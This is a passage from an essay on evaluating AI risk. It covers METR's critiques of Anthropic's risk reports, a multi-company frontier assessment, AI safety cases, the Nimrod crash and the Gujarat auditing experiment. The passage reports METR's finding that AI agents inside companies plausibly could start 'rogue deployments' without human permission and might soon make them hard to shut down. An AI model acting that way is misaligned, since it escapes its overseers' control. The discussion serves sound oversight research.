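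A perfect survey would still have left a gap between the second step and the fourth, because AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR gives the example of models that carry out every experiment while people choose the direction. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers spend 90% of a project's time carrying it out and 10% deciding what to do. If AI made the first part ten times faster and didn't change the second, the project would take 19% of the original time. Research would move more than five times as fast, and Anthropic could still truthfully say that no model had replaced a researcher.

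The third step, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, also lacked support. METR thought it was probably right, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for it.

The decision to use a survey has an innocent explanation, since the older tests had stopped being informative and nobody had good replacements. That does not explain the lack of any answer below 50% or the miscount, both of which were easy to avoid. The follow-ups, the missing answer and the wording of the table all tended to make the model look less capable. So did a smaller error, in which Anthropic dropped the word "modest" from its description of the software improvements and made the survey seem to rule out more than it had. The persuasion thesis predicts errors that tend in one direction, even if nobody planned them. Anthropic's openness is evidence against a plan, because METR learned of the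 faults from documents and answers that Anthropic had supplied.

### True claims and supported claims

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It rated the main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning and for whether it agreed with the claims, and the two ratings often differed.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
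| That is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

A report's conclusion can be true even if the report contains no severe test of it, in Mayo's sense. Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its report did not support it well, because a more dangerous model could have produced much the same survey result. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

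The faults METR found in its two months of review matter even if the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was correct. Someone worried only about that model could reasonably care only about the conclusion, but Anthropic will use the same kind of argument for its next model, and a method that would approve a dangerous model as readily as a safe one gives no protection against dangerous models. Most of the reassuring evidence also arrived after the release, too late to inform the decision it was supposed to justify.

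Public use also provides no evidence about models that a company keeps to itself, and Anthropic's researchers may be using such models to build the next generation. When METR returned in the summer to study that question, it had to rely much more on what Anthropic showed it.

### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster. The company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

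METR had the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the public one. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the acceleration just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

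The public wording was defensible if read literally, but it gave readers the impression that Anthropic could tell which side of the threshold it was on, when its distance from the threshold was far smaller than the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

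METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November, in an assessment based on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can grade the result clearly. A true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

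Bot Mutiny sets out the public part of the evidence. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single index, and METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Given the uncertainty in the models' scores, the figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026.

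If progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as in those two estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. That is below two, and Anthropic's sentence in August was about the effect of AI alone, so METR's later figures do not prove it false. But they make the sentence look badly chosen, because nobody could reliably tell 1.8 from 2.2 with evidence this uncertain.

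Staff opinion again proved unreliable. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for computers to run it, and the results may be useless.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,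 not on what it had observed from current models. The filing came five days after METR's reviews, but the timing does not show that the reviews prompted it.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It lists the kinds of material it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might slow research down.

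Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This is a stronger case for secrecy than Tesla had for blacking out descriptions of collisions. A competitor would want a measurement of which methods speed up AI research, and a company that fears a race also has a safety reason to keep it private. Anthropic let a trusted outsider see the material in confidence, which a company with something to hide would be less likely to do. The defence is weaker for the August report, because it is hard to see how a competitor could have used Anthropic's admission that the speed-up might exceed two.

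The redactions do not clearly make Anthropic look better either. Evidence of rapid progress may attract investors and alarm regulators, so an outsider cannot tell how the redacted material would affect opinion of the company. Mowshowitz may be right to infer that METR has a stronger case than it could publish, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

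Readers have to trust METR where they would otherwise have trusted Anthropic. This is an improvement, since METR does not sell the models and has criticised the company in print, but it has limits. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself, though it had not asked to.

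News reports spread the conclusion much more widely than the caveats. AP (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without saying there that the claim was limited to well-specified tasks.

In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of outsiders "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies was premature. She argued that companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Her objection applies to METR's November work as well as to Anthropic's reports. If outside specialists cannot see the evidence, they cannot find the mistakes METR found in the staff survey.

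### Four companies and a silent exit

METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and supervised them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text. In response to their comments, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

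These terms gave METR more editorial freedom than it had in most of its earlier work, but they had a serious weakness, which was that a company could withdraw silently, for any reason, before it approved the release of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and two had left after reading unwelcome private reports. The public would have seen an assessment of four companies, with no sign that two others had taken part. Unravelling cannot work in such a case, because readers do not know that anyone has stayed silent. Nothing published suggests that any company left, but outsiders could not tell from the report if one had.

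METR is open about other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to them. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR says it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. A reader who commented on the report's summary thought METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation.

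These terms probably softened the details more than the main finding, which was unflattering to the companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not have made such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to become less true within months.

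### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator that works from interviews depends on employees who feel free to talk. METR has evaluated OpenAI's models in partnership with the company for years, so it had reason to take notice when OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

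OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job.

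The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to, because a company can authorise its staff to work with an evaluator and still forbid them to share certain material or use certain channels. OpenAI had a legitimate complaint if the researchers broke such a rule, but the researchers have the stronger complaint if the rule was vague or if OpenAI enforced it because the information was unwelcome. To judge the dispute, outsiders would need to know what the three told METR and what OpenAI had permitted them to say.

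The dismissals could affect later reviews whichever account is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about their departure had discouraged open disagreement on safety. In the 2025 pilot at Anthropic, METR asked for private interviews so it could compare employees' answers with their employer's. An employee who is unsure which conversations could get them fired will probably share less with an evaluator, who may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

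## Safety cases, and the role of an opponent who argues against them

METR's reviewers read Anthropic's risk reports looking for weak steps and found several that the company had missed. Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long tried to get such criticism before anyone relies on a system. Many of them write safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to operate. Congress is considering requiring them for self-driving cars, and researchers have proposed them for AI models. A safety case has to explain why the test results matter, which many system cards fail to do. But people who already believe that a system is safe can write a safety case without learning anything, as the British Ministry of Defence found in 2006.

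### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

The defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a bay containing a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, points out that if he was right, every part may have worked as designed. Mechanics looking for broken parts would not have found the danger.

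A safety case should find dangers of that kind, and the Nimrod had a safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a project team at the ministry did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

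The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. But most of that flying provided little evidence about this danger, because the aircraft and its use had changed. In about 1979 the manufacturer added an air-conditioning pack, which kept the hot duct in use throughout the flight, and in about 1989 it added permanent refuelling equipment. The RAF then flew the fleet harder from the late 1990s. When work on the safety case began, aircraft with both additions had been flying for only about 12 years.

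Several statements in the safety case were simply false.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had neither a detector nor an extinguisher |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
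| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Aircrew could have corrected the second statement from memory, and mechanics could have done the same for the fourth. But very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case existed.

### How three organisations passed an open hazard

BAE had listed the danger from the duct as Hazard H73. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened to that hazard entry.

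1. BAE's staff did not properly assess H73. They left it "Open" and "Unclassified", along with many others: 40% of all hazards were open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.
2. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial handover meeting. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports.
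3. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with little supervision. Its members did not read the reports carefully and accepted the work. They then dealt with the outstanding hazards themselves, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. A late warning had come in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while the work was still under way.

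BAE responded to the review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel is fair. But it does not excuse the safety case, because BAE had listed the duct as a hazard and left it unassessed.

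### A customer that wanted the same answer

The RAF had owned the aircraft for decades, and the ministry needed a safety case mainly because regulations introduced in 2002 required one. BAE had to convince its customer, the ministry's project team, rather than the public. The team had access to the reports and could refuse them. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, such a buyer should be very hard to mislead, but this team was easy to mislead because it expected good news and did not look for anything else.

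The episode therefore partly supports and partly weakens the persuasion thesis. BAE wanted the customer to accept its work and kept quiet about what was unfinished, as the thesis predicts. The ministry and QinetiQ had nothing to sell, and complacency explains their conduct better. Financial pressure and upheaval also contributed. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the review, concludes that safety and airworthiness "slipped off the top of the agenda".

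The usual rival explanations, technical difficulty and secrecy, account for very little here. Anyone could have checked the duct's insulation by looking at it, and the people who approved the reports had access to them. A safety case can fail in this way whenever both its author and its reader find it convenient to conclude that the system is safe, whether or not the public is watching.

### What the review recommended

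Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he has called invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short Risk Case, backed by a single register of risks. The ministry and the armed forces would write the case themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority.

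Writing the case in-house would have helped with the false statements about the duct and the leaks. But it would not by itself have saved XV230, because the ministry's own team called H73 tolerable. Haddon-Cave's proposed definition of a Risk Case, "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable), still requires the author to confirm something.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) criticised a ministry culture that rewarded conformity. He praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", who asks the unwelcome question.

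Regulators have adopted that advice more readily than the new name. The Military Aviation Authority still requires a "safety case" and defines it as a compelling argument that the aircraft is safe. But it warns in its manual that the system depends on someone being able to challenge the claims, a skill that organisations often overlook. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, tells its inspectors in *Safety cases* that authors should openly identify the weaknesses in their own case, and it lists a "good news culture" among the symptoms of a bad safety case.

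### A worked safety case for an AI model

Engineers call a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. An invented example shows which parts of a case defeaters can challenge. A developer claims that its model cannot give novices serious help with a dangerous laboratory task, and tests this on a harmless stand-in task. One novice in ten can complete the stand-in using only the web. The developer decides in advance to count the model's help as serious if it raises the success rate to at least three in ten. The developer's safety case has three levels.

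1. **The claim.** The model cannot give novices serious help with the dangerous task.
2. **Two supporting claims.** In a two-day trial, the model does not give novices serious help with the stand-in. A model that could help with the dangerous task would also help with the stand-in.
3. **The evidence.** Twenty novices used the model and two completed the stand-in. Specialists compared the two tasks and found that they need the same skills.

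The inference is the step from the second level to the first. An opponent might raise these three objections.

| Target | Defeater | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | The model refused nearly every question in the trial, but determined users can get round its refusals | A new trial using a version that does not refuse |
| The inference | A real attacker could work for months, so both supporting claims could be true and the conclusion false | A third supporting claim, that extra time makes no difference, backed by a longer trial |
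| The claim | An outside tester reports that four out of five novices completed the dangerous task's hardest step with the model's help | Proof that the report is wrong, for example because the "novices" had laboratory training; otherwise the developer must withdraw the claim or change the model |

The first objection is an undercutting defeater, meaning it leaves the claim without enough support but does not show that the claim is false. The outside tester's report is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence that the claim is false.

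Bloomfield and Rushby, whose *Assurance 2.0* is a method for writing such cases, explain how to weigh evidence so that undercutting defeaters show up. One measure they describe compares how probable the evidence e is if the claim c is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. If the model adds nothing, the chance that exactly two of 20 novices succeed is 28.5%. If it raises the success rate to three in ten, that chance falls to 2.8%. The trial therefore scores 0.82, which is strong evidence.

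If the model refused to answer, however, a dangerous model would have produced two successes just as often as a harmless one. The score would then fall to zero, although the published result is the same. If the developer repeated the trial without refusals, two successes would restore the score to 0.82, while five would lower it to −0.70 and count against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such numbers for real systems. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high bring much of the benefit, because the author still has to ask what a bad system would have produced.

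They set a stricter rule for inferences: if the supporting claims are true, they should guarantee the conclusion. If they do not, the author has to add whatever is missing as a further claim. Early in a project, the author may not know what is missing, and can then add an unsupported claim that something is missing, which stays in the diagram as a reminder until somebody deals with it.

The outside tester's report could change what kind of argument the developer needs. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between an inability argument (the model cannot do harm) and a control argument (the model could do harm, but safeguards prevent it). If the report is correct, the developer might add safeguards and argue that they stop novices from getting help. That argument would need evidence about how well the safeguards resist attack, which the trial of 20 novices would not provide.

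### Searching for defeaters and arguing the opposite

Someone writing a safety case is badly placed to think of these objections, because they have usually been told the conclusion in advance. Even an honest writer can be affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, and by motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward a conclusion because one wants it to be true.

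Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for defeaters a required part of the case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. The author records each doubt and shows either that it is mistaken or how the system or the argument has changed to meet it. Some doubts will remain, and the method allows this if people have examined and consciously accepted them. The Nimrod safety case failed that test because it overlooked some dangers and left others open with a vague note that they needed further work.

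Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a countercase, a complete safety case for the opposite conclusion. In the invented example, someone would make the strongest argument they could that the model can give novices serious help. They might point out that it answers troubleshooting questions as well as experts do, that novices follow its advice, and that its mistakes are easy to notice. Writing a countercase leads people to look for evidence the original author had no reason to collect. OpenAI's published biology scores for o3 would have fit more naturally in a countercase than in the company's own argument.

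Barrett and colleagues say that frontier AI developers who assess their own systems have "inevitable blindspots." They recommend a "dialectical method" in which separate challengers explicitly aim to find flaws. Some challengers would work inside the company, and others would be "safety-case red-teamers" from outside it.

A single good objection can greatly reduce confidence in a case of this kind. In Barrett and colleagues' seven-part fragment of a cyber-attack argument, an opponent who reduced confidence in one part from 99.3% to 50% would cut confidence in the whole from 95% to 48%. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument needs all of them. Confidence would fall less if the developer had a second, separate line of argument.

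This advice is compatible with Haddon-Cave's. He wanted to bring the work in-house and they want to give some of it to outsiders, but the two proposals concern different jobs. People who operate a system should help write its safety case because they know facts that a consultant will miss. Someone else should argue against the case, since the operators share its assumptions.

### Whether opponents find more faults

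The reasoning is persuasive, but there is little direct evidence that these methods find more faults. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industry. They most often checked cases with peer review, defeaters and checklists, and preferred such methods to numerical scores. They also described obstacles, including extra work, poor guidance and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

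That is evidence that practitioners use defeaters, but it doesn't show that defeaters work. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so they may be unusually interested in such methods. Diemert and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical work on how practitioners use these techniques on real systems, after nearly two decades of research on developing them. They also cite several published reports of engineers using defeaters against confirmation bias in real projects, but reports of use can't show what the engineers would have missed without defeaters.

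Numerical methods have a discouraging record. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples published with several of these methods, had little success, and found some of the results implausible.

A convincing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant the same 20 faults in copies of a safety case, give half the copies to ordinary reviewers and half to people told to argue against the case, and count the faults each group found in the same time. They would also have to count false alarms, because an opponent who objects to everything wastes effort and may keep a good system out of use. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that excessive caution can have both effects.

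Individual cases offer weaker support. METR's reviewers, who were looking for flaws, found that a reassuring survey of 16 Anthropic employees had no answer below 50% and had counted a missing reply as a "no". Haddon-Cave was sure that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger to the Nimrod and prevented the accident. He was judging with hindsight, but the errors in the table above were so basic that a determined critic would probably have found at least some of them.

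Practitioners also disagree about whether answering an objection strengthens a safety case. Some think it only returns the argument to where it was before, while others think the case is stronger for having survived an attack. Some researchers who hold the second view report confidence as a count of resolved objections, or "defeaters", such as 18 out of 20. A developer seeking acceptance could easily inflate this count by listing many weak objections and answering them all. Readers could then confirm a score of 50 out of 50 from the document but learn almost nothing from it about the model.

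### An opponent on the same payroll

If the opponent works for the developer, the same pressures may affect both sides. An employee who is told to attack the safety case knows that a good objection could delay a product and annoy colleagues, and may settle for objections that the author can answer quickly. QinetiQ's conduct suggests that a separate company can be just as weak an opponent. It was supposed to give the ministry independent advice, but it had never clarified its role, and according to the review its approach was "fundamentally lax and compliant".

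Supporters of internal opponents can reply that external reviewers, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, are usually brought in only occasionally and late, when changing the design is expensive. An employee can object in the first month, see the raw data and know which question the team has been avoiding. In 2025, Anthropic's internal stress-testing team doubted some of the company's evidence, as did METR. A company can also reward its internal opponent for each serious flaw that others confirm, which brings the job closer to adversarial verification.

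Requiring the developer to document every objection and its answer is a further safeguard, because an outsider can then see whether the opponent tried. In the invented example, an expert would easily notice if nobody had asked about refusals or the length of the trial. This works only if the developer shares the full list with the outsider, including objections it considers settled.

These replies justify having an internal opponent, but not relying on one alone. They also don't settle how much it matters who pays the outsider. Economists have tested this in a field experiment with auditors.

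A record is also useless unless someone has to act on it. BAE's reports on the Nimrod already contained what was in effect a long list of unanswered doubts, including H73. The ministry could have refused to accept the work until BAE had closed every hazard or a named senior officer had accepted the remaining risk in writing. An AI company could adopt the same rule for releasing a model, and let the opponent who argues against its safety case decide whether an objection has been answered.

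## A field experiment on who appoints and pays auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must file an outside environmental audit every year, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In 2009 and 2010, four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed those terms for about half of the eligible factories in two regions, chosen by lottery. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors under the old terms often reported illegal pollution as legal, and that the new terms prevented most of these false reports. Nobody can rerun the Cruise or Tesla cases with different incentives, but the Gujarat trial assigned incentives at random, so it is the closest thing to a causal test of whether wanting acceptance distorts verification.

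### The usual system

Gujarat's High Court created the audits after farmers sued in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

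The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But prices suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for only $200 to $300. The board distrusted the reports and gave them only a cursory review.

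### The new terms

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The lottery assigned 233 of them to new terms, which had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever it reported.
3. Engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places.
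4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, there is an 89% chance that a college will re-measure at least one of them.

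Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old terms. Auditors there had not been told to expect checks, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at 408 plants across both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old terms, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, and only 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

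Readings might cluster below a limit for innocent reasons. Plants might clean up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. In either case, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, so some auditors had reported clean plants as dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement. Some false readings therefore probably came more from skipping work than from wanting to flatter the client.

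The next table covers all the pollutants, using their estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

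In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors. Measurement difficulty cannot explain the old results either, because the colleges used the same methods as the auditors.

### What the factories did

Plants under the new terms also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, mostly because of cleaner waste water. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

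The two results are compatible because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and many of them remained above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's utilities disconnected over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

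The size of the reduction is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the old terms raise the estimate, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

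### Which part mattered

The trial shows that the package worked, but not that changing who paid the auditors was the reason. The re-measurement could explain the whole improvement, since an auditor who expects a second inspection has reason to be careful whoever pays. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a fixed fee would not stop them from shopping for a lenient one. Without re-measurement, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Re-measurement alone would also be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of sampling will be tempted to skip the sampling.

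The bonus began only in the second year, so its timing gives some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors working under the new terms reported higher pollution from the first season, but their readings fell over the first year, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while reports on the other plants stayed roughly flat. Most likely, auditors became more accurate once accuracy affected their pay.

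That evidence is weaker than the main comparison because all the plants under the new terms got the bonus at the same time. The researchers had also drawn new random assignments for the second year and shown auditors how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings. Some auditors may have improved because of the feedback rather than the money.

### What India adopted

In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state and having plants pay a fixed fee. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can choose. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, the board had not introduced on-site re-measurement and its officials were still checking the reports themselves. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

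National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) have a similar gap. They require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines and do not require anyone to re-measure a sample of readings. They also list audits assigned by a project's own developer among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Government inspectors can still visit, and their findings prevail if they conflict with an auditor's. The trial provides no estimate of how well such a reduced version works, and by Duflo and colleagues' reasoning, the rules omit the part that makes bribery risky.

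Accurate reports are useful only if people read them. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment says that audit findings are rarely public and often go unused.

### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the issuer (the company or government that sells the bond) is to repay. The largest agencies once charged investors for their ratings but now charge issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, according to *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011). During the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

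*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's bond ratings with Moody's. While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, meaning those that would bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. A change in the economy would probably have affected both agencies' ratings, so S&P's switch to charging issuers is a better explanation for the rise.

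However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, and issuers that pay an agency may give it more private information. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang that comes closer to testing accuracy. It found that within one agency, a surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

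Charging investors for credit ratings does not remove the conflict of interest either, because an investor who already owns a bond wants it to look safe. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

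Defenders of the current system reply that an agency's reputation restrains it, since issuers have no use for ratings that nobody trusts. The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008–2009 crisis, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often. That shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly. If 10% of top-rated bonds and 40% of low-rated bonds default, the ranking is correct, but anyone who bought a top-rated bond believing it was nearly riskless has been badly misled.

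Reputation encourages accurate auditing only if the customer wants accuracy. In Gujarat the customer was the plant being audited, so a reputation for leniency could bring in work. However, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. They accept that reputation should work better in a market with a few large agencies, but they think recent American history shows that it is unreliable without regulatory oversight.

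### What carries over to AI

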